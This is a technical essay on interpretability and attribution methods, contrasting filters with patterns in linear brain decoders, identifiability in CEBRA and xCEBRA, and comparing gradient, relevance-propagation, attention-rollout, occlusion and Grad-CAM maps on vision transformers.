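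To find out how the signal appears in the electrodes, we need the pattern:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{var}(\hat s)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the electrodes and $\hat s=w\cdot x$ is the decoder's output. With a variance of 1 for the signal and 4 for the noise,

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{var}(\hat s)=1$$

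so the pattern is $(1,0)$. Each entry is the covariance between an electrode and the output, divided by the output's variance. Electrode 2 gets zero because its noise is unrelated to the output, from which the decoder has removed that noise.

| Vector | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (input gradient) | 1 | −1 | If this electrode's reading rises by 1 and the other stays the same, how much does the output change? |
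| Pattern | 1 | 0 | When the output is higher by 1, how much higher is this electrode's reading on average? |

Haufe and colleagues contrast brain surgery with a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient. The interface needs only a good filter, but such a filter would be a poor guide for the surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function originates before removing tissue.

The sign of a weight doesn't show which channels are suppressors. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of connections between brain regions, gives an example in which one connection equals the target minus noise and the other equals the noise. The best model adds them to cancel the noise, so both have a weight of 1. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, would not identify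 the suppressor either. For a linear decoder and a reference of zero, it multiplies each weight by its channel's reading, so the noise channel still gets a score.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes many popular methods for marking suppressors, but a method that did not mark electrode 2 would misrepresent the decoder. One score per electrode is not enough to answer both questions in the table.

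### Objections to patterns

A pattern can also mislead people, because it can mark an electrode that we could unplug without changing the decoder's output. Suppose that we add a third electrode that records the signal plus some noise of its own. The decoder already recovers the signal exactly from the first two, so it gives the third a weight of zero. The third electrode still rises and falls with the signal, and its entry in the pattern is 1.

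A pattern shows where activity varied with a decoder's output, and some of those areas may have contributed nothing to the decoder's decisions. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* nonetheless uses patterns to determine which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

The pattern also depends on how good the decoder is. If it never learned to cancel the noise and simply outputs the reading at electrode 1, its filter is $(1,0)$, which looks right. Its pattern is

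$$a=\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}5\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the noise electrode has a high value, because the output is mostly noise. Patterns describe the decoder's output, so they describe the brain signal only to the extent that the decoder has isolated it. Decoders often isolate it only partly. On two public two-class datasets of brain recordings, XCM was right 60% of the time for finger movements and 54% for imagined movements, where guessing would give about 50%.

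How much a suppressor distorts the filter depends on how cleanly it records the shared noise. If electrode 2 has extra noise of its own with variance $\tau^2$, its best weight relative to electrode 1 is

$$-\frac{\operatorname{var}(n)}{\operatorname{var}(n)+\tau^2}$$

With a shared noise variance of 4, this is −1 when $\tau^2=0$, −0.5 when $\tau^2=4$ and −0.1 when $\tau^2=36$. So a filter is not always a bad guide to the signal. A signal-free electrode gets a large weight only if it detects the noise well, although several electrodes can detect it jointly. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, say that maps of linear weights are hard to interpret because predictors are correlated, signals are weak and there are many variables.

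Researchers still use patterns regularly. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the formula to magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. It keeps only the absolute values, because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as which class is labelled 1. Even a correct pattern at the sensors doesn't locate the source inside the head, because one source affects many sensors. The pattern also doesn't show that the tissue at the source is necessary for the function, which the surgeon would also want to know.

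### Patterns for deep networks

Much of the work on EEG networks interprets weights or responses directly. *Semi-supervised generative and discriminative adversarial learning for motor imagery-based brain–computer interface* lists studies that correlated inputs with unit responses, plotted convolution weights, computed gradients for single trials, or passed relevance back through the layers. It concludes that studying responses and weights is a good way to identify what affected the decision, but that this does not explicitly describe the underlying patterns. The distinction between filters and patterns therefore also applies to deep networks.

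The obvious extension to deep networks, computing the covariance between each electrode and the network's output, can fail completely because covariance detects only linear relations. Many decoders of imagined movement rely on the strength of a brain rhythm, which is roughly the square of a voltage. If the voltage is distributed symmetrically around zero, its covariance with its own square is zero. The covariance pattern would then be zero at the electrode that supplies the rhythm, although the input gradient there would be nonzero at any moment when the voltage was not zero.

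PatternNet, which Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues proposed in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), instead estimates a separate pattern for each unit from the covariance between the unit and its inputs. It then runs the backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights, so the map shows an estimate of the signal in the input.

Estimating the patterns one unit at a time can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose, in a purely linear version of the method, that a first layer copies the two electrodes into two hidden units and a second layer subtracts one unit from the other. This network computes the same output as the single-layer decoder, and its second layer's pattern is $(1,0)$. But the hidden unit that copies electrode 1 has a pattern of $(1,0.8)$ over the electrodes, because electrode 2 shares most of electrode 1's noise. The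 backward pass multiplies the two layers' patterns and gives $(1,0.8)$, whereas the single-layer decoder got $(1,0)$.

The error disappears if we compute the patterns of a whole layer together. With the layer's weights as the columns of $W$ and $\Sigma_h$ as the covariance matrix of its units, the general form of the pattern formula is

$$A=\Sigma_x W\,\Sigma_h^{-1}$$

In the example, $W$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_h=\Sigma_x$, so $A$ is also the identity and the final map is $(1,0)$. This is exact for linear layers whose covariance matrix has an inverse, but only approximate when there are ReLUs between the layers.

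### When the latent variables are blends

Researchers often care about the latent variables themselves, for example when one seems to track an animal's position. A saliency map for a latent variable shows how that variable responds to each input channel. The map is informative only if retraining the encoder would produce the same variable.

Suppose that an encoder has two latent variables, $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=x_2$, so each depends on a single electrode. A later layer computes the output $y=3z_1+z_2$. We now rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the later layer to match:

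$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2},\qquad y=\frac{4z_1'-2z_2'}{\sqrt2}$$

| Quantity | Gradient before the rotation | Gradient after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First latent variable | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Second latent variable | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Output | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

After the rotation, the two latent variables have the same map in absolute value, and neither corresponds to a single electrode. The output's gradient doesn't change, because the rotation cancels in the chain rule. In general, if $z'=Lz$ for an invertible matrix $L$, the gradient of each new variable is a weighted sum of the old variables' gradients, with weights from the corresponding row of $L$.

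A training method is identifiable if its solution is unique up to some known kind of change. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, introduced CEBRA, a method for neural recordings with a result of this kind. Its encoder turns the activity at each moment into a short code. Training picks a reference moment, a positive sample that is close to it in time or in the animal's behaviour, and many negative samples. It then minimises

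$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\psi(x,y_+)+\log\sum_j e^{\psi(x,y_j)}\Big]$$

where $\psi$ measures the similarity of two codes. This pulls the reference and positive samples together and pushes the negative samples away. If the similarity is a dot product, rotating all the codes by the same angle leaves every similarity unchanged, and so leaves the training objective unchanged too. Nothing in the objective can tell our two encoders apart.

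In theory, the ambiguity is no worse than this kind of linear mixing if certain assumptions hold. The true latent variables must spread evenly over their range and change over time in a way that matches the chosen similarity measure, and different latent states must produce different neural activity. Under these assumptions, a CEBRA encoder trained to the optimum recovers the true variables up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) stresses that the guarantee no longer applies if the assumptions fail, and suggests treating each such method as a test of a hypothesis about the data.

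Many uses of CEBRA work despite linear ambiguity. In recordings from the hippocampus of rats on a 1.6-metre track, Schneider, Lee and Mathis decoded the rat's position with a median error of 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm when they trained with shuffled position labels. Their decoder looked up the nearest codes, and a rotation doesn't change which codes are nearest. They also found that CEBRA's codes agreed better across rats than those of competing methods, but they measured agreement after fitting a linear transformation from one rat's code to another's. High agreement therefore doesn't mean that the first latent variable is the same in two rats. As *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) points out, CEBRA can align animals even if the recorded neurons are completely different, so a shared latent variable would still need a separate map for each animal.

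The same question applies to the saliency maps that Liu and colleagues drew for single latent variables of an autoencoder. Flipping a variable's sign, as discussed earlier, is one special case of a linear transformation of the latent variables. Blending several variables together is another, so a saliency map of a single variable is worth interpreting only if training rules out blends as well as sign flips.

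### Inverting the encoder's gradient

Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, extend CEBRA to produce attribution maps that, under stated assumptions, stay correct even when the encoder mixes its input channels. Their method, xCEBRA, treats the recording as $x=g(z)$, where $g$ is an unknown function that turns latent variables into neural activity, and tries to find which neurons each group of latent variables affects. These effects appear in the Jacobian of $g$, the table $J_g$ of derivatives of each neuron's activity with respect to each latent variable. A zero in the table means that the variable has no effect on that neuron.

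The method has three steps:

1. Split the latent variables into groups, such as one for position and one for everything else, and train a part of the encoder $f$ for each group with its own contrastive objective. Labels such as the animal's position define the positive samples for all but one group, which can use time alone.
2. Add a penalty on the squared size of the encoder's Jacobian, $\lambda\lVert J_f\rVert^2$.
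3. Compute the pseudo-inverse of the trained encoder's Jacobian, $J_f^+$, and use it as the map. Schneider and colleagues call this the inverted neuron gradient.

If training succeeds, the encoder recovers each group up to a linear map within the group, so $f(g(z))=Bz$. The matrix $B$ consists of one block per group and has zeros everywhere else. Differentiating gives $J_fJ_g=B$, and with the smallest possible $J_f$,

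$$J_f^{+}=J_g\,B^{-1}$$

The inverse of $B$ has the same blocks, so variables still blend within a group but not across groups. If no variable in a group affects a neuron, that neuron's map is zero for the group.

The penalty in step 2 is necessary because neurons are often redundant. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value, $x_1=x_2=z$. An encoder can recover $z$ by reading the first neuron or by averaging both. The two methods agree on all real data, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. The pseudo-inverses of these gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and only the second shows that $z$ affects both neurons. The penalty selects the average because its gradient is smaller. An ordinary decoder's input gradient has the same ambiguity, because two decoders can agree on all real recordings and still have different gradients.

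The earlier example with a noise electrode shows what the inversion adds, and what it needs. Let the latent variables be the signal and the noise. An encoder that recovers both has the Jacobian on the left, and its inverse is on the right:

$$J_f=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_f^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of the inverse is $(1,0)$, the correct pattern for the signal, and the second shows that the noise reaches both electrodes. But if the encoder recovers only the signal, its Jacobian is the single row $(1,-1)$, and the pseudo-inverse, $(0.5,-0.5)$, marks the noise electrode just as the plain gradient does. So the inversion corrects for suppressors only if the latent variables also account for the noise. The pattern formula doesn't need them to, because it accounts for the noise through the data's covariance.

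Schneider and colleagues generated ten synthetic datasets, each with 100,000 time steps and 50 simulated neurons. Two groups of three latent variables moved at random inside a box. The first group affected all 50 neurons and the second affected only the last 25, so a correct map is zero for the second group on the first 25 neurons. A plain gradient will generally not be zero there, because an encoder can use the first 25 neurons to estimate the first group and subtract its effect from the last 25. This makes the first 25 neurons suppressors. The researchers report that their method separated zero from non-zero entries better than feature ablation, Shapley values and other gradient-based methods.

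These datasets follow the theorem's assumptions closely, with independent latent variables and no noise outside them. Real neurons fire irregularly, and behavioural variables are rarely independent. For example, a rat at the end of a track has to turn round, so its position partly predicts its direction. Schneider and colleagues offer one safeguard. If the labels are unrelated to the recording, the contrastive loss for $N$ negative samples cannot fall below $\log N$ in the limit of many samples, so a loss near that value indicates that the map for that group is meaningless. A lower loss shows that the labels are related to the recording, but it doesn't confirm the independence that the theorem requires.

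They also applied the method to simulated cells and to recordings of rat grid cells, which are neurons that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places. The true Jacobian is unknown for the real recordings, so a map can only be compared with the results of other analyses of the same cells.

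## Which attribution methods work without spatial correspondence?

Input gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion all work without spatial correspondence, because they score the input directly rather than mapping a grid of hidden units onto the image. Each relies on a different assumption instead. Attention rollout and its gradient-weighted successors are intermediate cases for transformers. They track how tokens mix but omit much of the remaining computation.

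An attribution method that does not need spatial correspondence does not necessarily produce faithful maps. In tests on vision transformers, some versions of Grad-CAM outperform integrated gradients, while others do no better than chance.

| Method | Where the map lies | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Input values | Tiny changes are a fair guide to larger ones |
| Gradient times input | Input values | The network is roughly linear between a zero input and this one |
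| Integrated gradients | Input values | A suitable reference input and path |
| Relevance propagation | Input values | Sensible rules for dividing each layer's output among its inputs |
| Attention rollout | Patches | Attention weights measure how much information moves |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Patches | What raises the score passes through the attention weights |
| Occlusion | Chosen regions of the input | The network responds sensibly to a picture with a hole in it |

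### Gradients and gradient times input

The plain gradient map scores each input value $x_i$ by $|\partial y/\partial x_i|$. Gradient times input uses $x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$, which in a linear network equals what $x_i$ adds to the output.

Both fail when the output has levelled off, as in the earlier example $y=1-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now pixels instead of hidden activations. When both pixels are 1, the gradients are zero, so both maps are blank.

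Gradient times input also depends on which input value is represented as zero. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of subtracting an average colour from every picture. A pixel of that colour then has the value zero, so it scores zero however strongly the output depends on it.

In deep networks, gradients are also noisy. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, attribute this to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of a deep network come to resemble random noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the picture with random noise added:

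$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}(x+\text{noise}_n)$$

The result looks cleaner, but Achtibat and colleagues found it no more faithful than a random map on ViT-B/16. Even a noise-free gradient marks suppressor variables. Pattern-based attribution tries to avoid marking them.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with levelling off by adding up gradients on the way from a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

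$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

If the baseline is a black picture, the path runs through ever brighter copies of the photograph. By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides gives

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=y(x)-y(x')$$

This property is called completeness. The scores account for the whole difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline.

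In the two-pixel example with a baseline of (0, 0), both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each pixel therefore gets ½, the same as its Shapley value. With a baseline of (1, 0), both pixels get 0, because the score is already 1 at the baseline. Completeness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine which baseline to use. On a photograph, a black baseline assigns zero attribution to every black pixel, including those of a black dog. Some variants average over baselines drawn from the data, and others start from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it.

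Computers approximate the integral with a sum, and in transformers the error can be large. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) used 50 steps and measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the output. Over seven transformers, the gap averaged 6.2 for integrated gradients and 8.3 for gradient times input. They also prove that no fixed number of steps can rule out a large error.

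The gradients along the path are noisy too. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide the change in output at each step, $\delta y^{(k)}$, among the pixels by a softmax of their squared gradients:

$$\phi_i=\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{g^{(k)}\odot g^{(k)}}{\tau}\right)\delta y^{(k)}$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient at step $k$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and a larger temperature $\tau$ spreads the scores more evenly. A test on ViT-Base revealed the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 0.693, against 0.535 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.692 for an earlier method that also uses squared gradients. The improvement in ranking therefore seems to come mostly from the squaring. The new method's main advantage over the earlier one is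 that its maps change less when the picture changes slightly. Its drawback is that all the weights are positive, so within any one step every pixel gets a score of the same sign, and the map cannot show the dog's ears raising the score while the cat's whiskers lower it.

### Correcting the gradients in a transformer

Mehri and colleagues explain why gradient times input works worse in transformers than in convolutional networks. In a network of convolutions and ReLUs, the output at a given photograph is a linear function of the input and the biases, so

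$$y=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\sum_b b\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b}$$

Transformers also multiply and divide activations, and the equation fails for these operations. For $y=x_1x_2$, gradient times input gives $x_1x_2$ to each factor, so the total is twice the output. For $y=x_1/x_2$, the two scores are $x_1/x_2$ and $-x_1/x_2$, which add up to zero.

Layer normalisation divides a token by the spread of its own numbers, so doubling the token leaves the result almost unchanged. The gradient in the token's own direction is therefore close to zero. A ViT's classifier takes the normalised class token as input, so if we multiply each of the token's 768 pre-normalisation numbers by its gradient, the products add up to roughly zero, whatever score the model gives the class "dog".

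LibraGrad leaves the network's outputs alone and changes only the backward pass:

- In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants, so gradients pass only through the content that the tokens supply.
- In layer normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- In activation functions that multiply their input by a gate, it treats the gate as a constant.
- Where two branches of the network multiply each other, it halves the gradient of each branch.

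These changes make the contributions of the inputs and biases add up exactly to the output, but they also make the map omit some of the output's real dependence on the inputs. In the division example, LibraGrad now assigns all of $x_1/x_2$ to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, although changing $x_2$ would change the result. Similarly, it assigns no contribution to a patch that affects the dog score only by shifting the class token's attention toward another patch.

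Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on ViT-B with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They covered the most important parts of each picture first and scored how far accuracy fell, so higher scores are better. Covering parts in a random order scored 26.5. In the table, a plus sign marks versions that combine maps from several layers, and GenAtt is a gradient-weighted attention method.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad | Puts hidden tokens' scores directly on patches? |
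|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 38.6 | No |
| GenAtt | 58.2 | 61.6 | No |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 | Yes |
| GradCAM+ | 45.6 | 61.4 | Yes |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | Yes |

Mehri and colleagues recommend FullGrad+, which adds up gradient times activation at every layer, along with the bias contributions, and shows each token's total on the patch with the same index. This last step brings back the assumption that tokens stand for their own patches. Gradient times input does not need that assumption, but it gained much less from the correction.

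The assumption may do little harm in ViT-B, whose tokens stay fairly local, but it is riskier in networks that mix their tokens more. In *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) estimated what part of the input a patch token had extracted in one vision transformer, and found that this part extended beyond the token's own neighbourhood in deeper layers.

Correcting layer normalisation matters most. On another transformer, EVA2-S, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all the corrections, 65.2 without the attention correction, 49.9 without the layer normalisation correction and 48.0 with none.

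### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the dog score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the input. For a layer that computes $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example, a dog score of 5 came from floppy ears (3 × 2) and whiskers (−1 × 1), so the ears get a relevance of 6 and the whiskers −1. Apart from what the biases and $\varepsilon$ absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

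In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, this rule gives the same map as gradient times input, so any improvement has to come from other rules. The γ-rule increases positive weights before dividing the relevance. In the example, γ = 1 doubles the ears' contribution to 12 and leaves the whiskers' at −1. Rescaling these to sum to 5 gives about 5.5 and −0.5. This reduces noise, but it also understates the evidence against the class.

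Transformers need further rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions left out the MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, covers the whole network:

1. When attention weights multiply the tokens' content, each side gets half of the relevance.
2. The softmax passes relevance back to the attention scores $a_i$ by the rule $R_i=a_i\big(R'_i-s_i\sum_jR'_j\big)$, where $s_i$ are the attention weights and $R'_i$ their relevance.
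3. Layer normalisation passes relevance through unchanged.

Unlike LibraGrad, AttnLRP assigns relevance to a patch for affecting where attention goes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses a closely related version of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, so AttnLRP and LibraGrad differ mainly in how they modify the backward pass. Neither method is implementation invariant.

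Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/16 and ImageNet. They removed parts of each picture in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) 4.71, integrated gradients 1.54 and gradient times input 0.80.

The attention rules contributed little to this result. An earlier version of LRP, which sends no relevance through the softmax, scored 6.06 with the γ-rule and only 2.53 with the ε-rule. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that accurate maps for vision transformers require tuning γ. Their softmax rule also loses some relevance to a hidden bias term. Mehri and colleagues found that AttnLRP's scores differed from the output by 13.6 on average, a larger gap than for gradient times input.

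Relevance propagation also needs a rule for each operation in the network. Nishankar and colleagues could run AttnLRP on only one of their seven transformers, because the published software had no rules for the kinds of attention in the other six. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by applying rules to the basic operations that deep learning software records for automatic differentiation.

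### Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention

Attention rollout keeps track of how tokens mix. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer $\ell$ to get a table $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R_\ell=\tfrac12(A_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

Row $p$ of the result estimates how much information from each original patch has reached token $p$. The columns still refer to the original patches, so the map does not depend on the final tokens corresponding to places in the input.

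Suppose that a transformer has two layers and two tokens, a dog patch and a cat patch, and that the classifier reads only the first token. Let the attention weights be

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity and multiplying gives

$$R_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.10&0.90\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.10\\0.30&0.70\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.36&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

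The map is the first row, which gives 75% to the dog patch and 25% to the cat patch. The last layer's attention weights alone would give 50% to each. They leave out the residual connection and the dog content that the second token received in the first layer.

The factor of ½ assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. If attention supplied only a tenth of each update, the cat patch's share would fall from 25% to about 7%. Rollout also leaves out the content that attention carries, so the cat patch would keep its 25% even if it sent a vector of zeros. It leaves out the MLPs too. Because it doesn't use the class score either, its maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical.

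Chefer and colleagues made rollout class-specific by weighting the attention with gradients and relevance scores. GenAtt, their simpler later version, uses gradients alone:

$$\bar A_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_\ell}\odot A_\ell\Big),\qquad R_\ell=R_{\ell-1}+\bar A_\ell R_{\ell-1}$$

To continue the example, suppose the dog score's gradients for the first token's attention weights are (1, 1) in the first layer and (2, −1) in the second. Multiplying them by the weights and setting negative values to zero gives (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0). The first row becomes (1.8, 0.2) after one layer and (3.6, 0.4) after two, so the dog patch now has 90% of the total.

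In the second layer, the cat patch's contribution was −0.5 before the method set it to zero, so the map does not show that attention to the cat lowered the dog score. GenAtt does not follow relevance through the MLPs, which affect the map only through the gradients. Achtibat and colleagues also point to checkerboard artefacts in maps of this kind. But on ViT-B/16 their gradient-weighted version scored 2.60, about twice plain rollout's 1.31.

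### Occlusion

Occlusion needs neither gradients nor access to the hidden layers. It covers a region $B$ with a replacement $r$, such as a grey square, and records how much the score falls:

$$O_B=y(x)-y(x_{B\leftarrow r})$$

We choose the regions, so the map is always defined over the input. The same procedure works for a Perceiver, a fully connected encoder, or a recording in which we silence one electrode at a time.

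Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. In the two-pixel example, covering either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of zero. RISE reduces this problem by covering many random parts of the picture at once and giving each pixel the average score of the pictures in which it stayed visible. Shapley values handle the problem more thoroughly but take far more computation.

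A harder problem is that a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the square hides the dog's head, or because its sharp edges disrupt the network's processing. Silencing one electrode while its neighbours stay active is just as unnatural. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) judged 6,000 maps for a vision transformer by deleting their highest-ranked pixels, and found that the ranking of the attribution methods depended heavily on which of nine replacements filled the deleted pixels. A blurred or realistic replacement looks more natural, but it may leave some evidence in place or add new evidence.

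Occlusion is also slow. Covering each of our classifier's 196 squares in turn takes 196 runs of the network, and finer maps take more. Nishankar and colleagues' version needed 11 seconds per picture.

### Comparisons on vision transformers

The results for Grad-CAM depend on which version the researchers used. Achtibat and colleagues weighted the last block's attention map with gradients and got a score of 0.27, well below the 1.54 for integrated gradients. Mehri and colleagues tested GradCAM+, which averages over several layers of tokens, and it outscored integrated gradients by 45.6 to 35.4. The two tests used different metrics, but the two versions of Grad-CAM also have little in common.

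Three comparisons from 2026 used three more versions. Nishankar and colleagues used the normalised tokens before attention in the last block of ViT-B/16. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of the small transformer ViT-Tiny, on the WM-811K dataset of wafer maps from chip manufacturing. *What Helps---and What Hurts* used AGCAM, which combines gradients with attention, on a transformer with 196 patches.

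| Network and data | Measure | Grad-CAM version | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-S | Agreement between scores and changes in output (higher is better) | 0.013 | RISE 0.089, occlusion 0.079, integrated gradients 0.016, AttnLRP −0.025, input gradient −0.050, rollout −0.120 |
| ViT-Tiny, WM-811K | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.492 | Rollout 0.221, random 0.480 |
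| 196-patch transformer, ImageNet | Area between the two removal curves (higher is better) | 0.369 | LRP 0.340, rollout 0.269 |

The first row is weak evidence. Across all eight networks in the study, the differences between methods on this measure were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The measure also favours RISE and occlusion, because it is calculated by covering pixels and recording the change in output, which is how those two methods build their maps.

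Two choices may explain AttnLRP's negative score, which is surprising after its success in Achtibat and colleagues' test. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. They also describe using the ε-rule in the linear layers, whereas Achtibat and colleagues had found that AttnLRP's performance in vision transformers depends mostly on the γ-rule.

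In the second row, Grad-CAM did no better than random. If the researchers took the map at the last layer's output, it would have been blank, as derived earlier, and the order of removal would have been arbitrary. Rollout's advantage did not carry over to MVTec, a set of industrial inspection photographs, where RISE beat it. In the third row, AGCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, outperformed both rollout and LRP, although it is closer to Chefer and colleagues' methods than to the original Grad-CAM.

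Researchers disagree about how well such removal tests measure faithfulness. Even if the tests are accurate, they support replacing Grad-CAM with only some of the methods that don't rely on spatial correspondence. On a standard ViT, they provide good support for AttnLRP with a tuned γ, but not for plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is fast, specific to a class, and usually less noisy than raw gradients. Nishankar and colleagues report these average times per picture over their eight networks (AttnLRP's is for ViT-B/16 alone):

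| Method | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 |
| Input gradient | 31.9 |
| AttnLRP | 57.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 479.6 |
| RISE | 669.9 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 |

Grad-CAM is fast enough to use on thousands of pictures, where occlusion would take hours, though speed alone is no reason to prefer it to an input gradient. Unlike attention rollout, Grad-CAM can also give different maps for a dog and a cat in the same picture.

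Grad-CAM's maps are also easier to read. On ViT-B/16, 56% of their heat fell inside the object's outline, compared with 30% for the input gradient and 18% for a random map. These figures measure localisation, not how faithfully the maps reflect the model's computation.

Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much the maps changed when they altered the picture slightly. On a ResNet-50, the change was 0.27 for Grad-CAM and 0.77 for the input gradient. On ViT-B/16, it was 1.94 for Grad-CAM, 2.69 for the input gradient and 1.11 for integrated gradients, so integrated gradients were the steadiest of the three. When they repeated the test on 100 pictures with their own code for Grad-CAM, its change on ViT-B/16 was 0.27, the same as on the ResNet-50. The stability of a Grad-CAM map can therefore depend heavily on the software.

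Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation disappears in some newer designs. EfficientViT replaces the softmax in attention with a linear formula that needs less computation. On its larger version, only 27% of Grad-CAM's heat fell on the object, compared with 38% for the input gradient. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention giving every position access to the whole picture, and report that activations in the last feature map were more evenly spread than in another transformer. Access to the whole picture can't be the whole explanation, because every token in ViT-B/16 has it too, and Grad-CAM located objects well there. They did not measure whether EfficientViT's hidden positions still depend mainly on their own squares.

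## How can a map be tested on a given network?

The claims behind a map need separate tests, because each can be false while the others are true. We test the place claim by altering parts of the input and seeing which hidden positions respond. We test the dependence claim by disconnecting part of the input, so that we know where the map should show no heat. We test the origin claim by adding a signal to input channels we choose. Two popular tests, weight randomisation and pixel deletion, show less than people often assume.

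### Altering one place at a time

The simplest test of place needs only the encoder. We alter one square of the photograph, run the encoder again, and measure how much the activations change at each hidden position:

$$D_{pq}=\lVert h_p(x\text{ with square }q\text{ altered})-h_p(x)\rVert$$

For a 14 × 14 grid, this takes 196 runs plus one for the original photograph. It is tempting to ask whether altering square $q$ has its largest effect at position $q$. But a heatmap is valid only if position $p$ responds mostly to square $p$, which is a different question. An example with three patch tokens shows how the answers can differ:

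| | Square 1 altered | Square 2 altered | Square 3 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change in token 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Change in token 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Altering a square always has its largest effect on the token with the same number. But token 3 responds twice as strongly to each of the other squares as to its own, so heat drawn over square 3 would be in the wrong place. A token that stores a summary of the whole picture could behave like this.

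Adding faint noise to a square gives roughly the same information as the gradient share. Replacing the square with one from another photograph also reveals units whose responses have levelled off, such as an ear detector already at its maximum. Each replacement should differ from its original by a similar amount, because swapping one piece of blank wall for another changes little anywhere.

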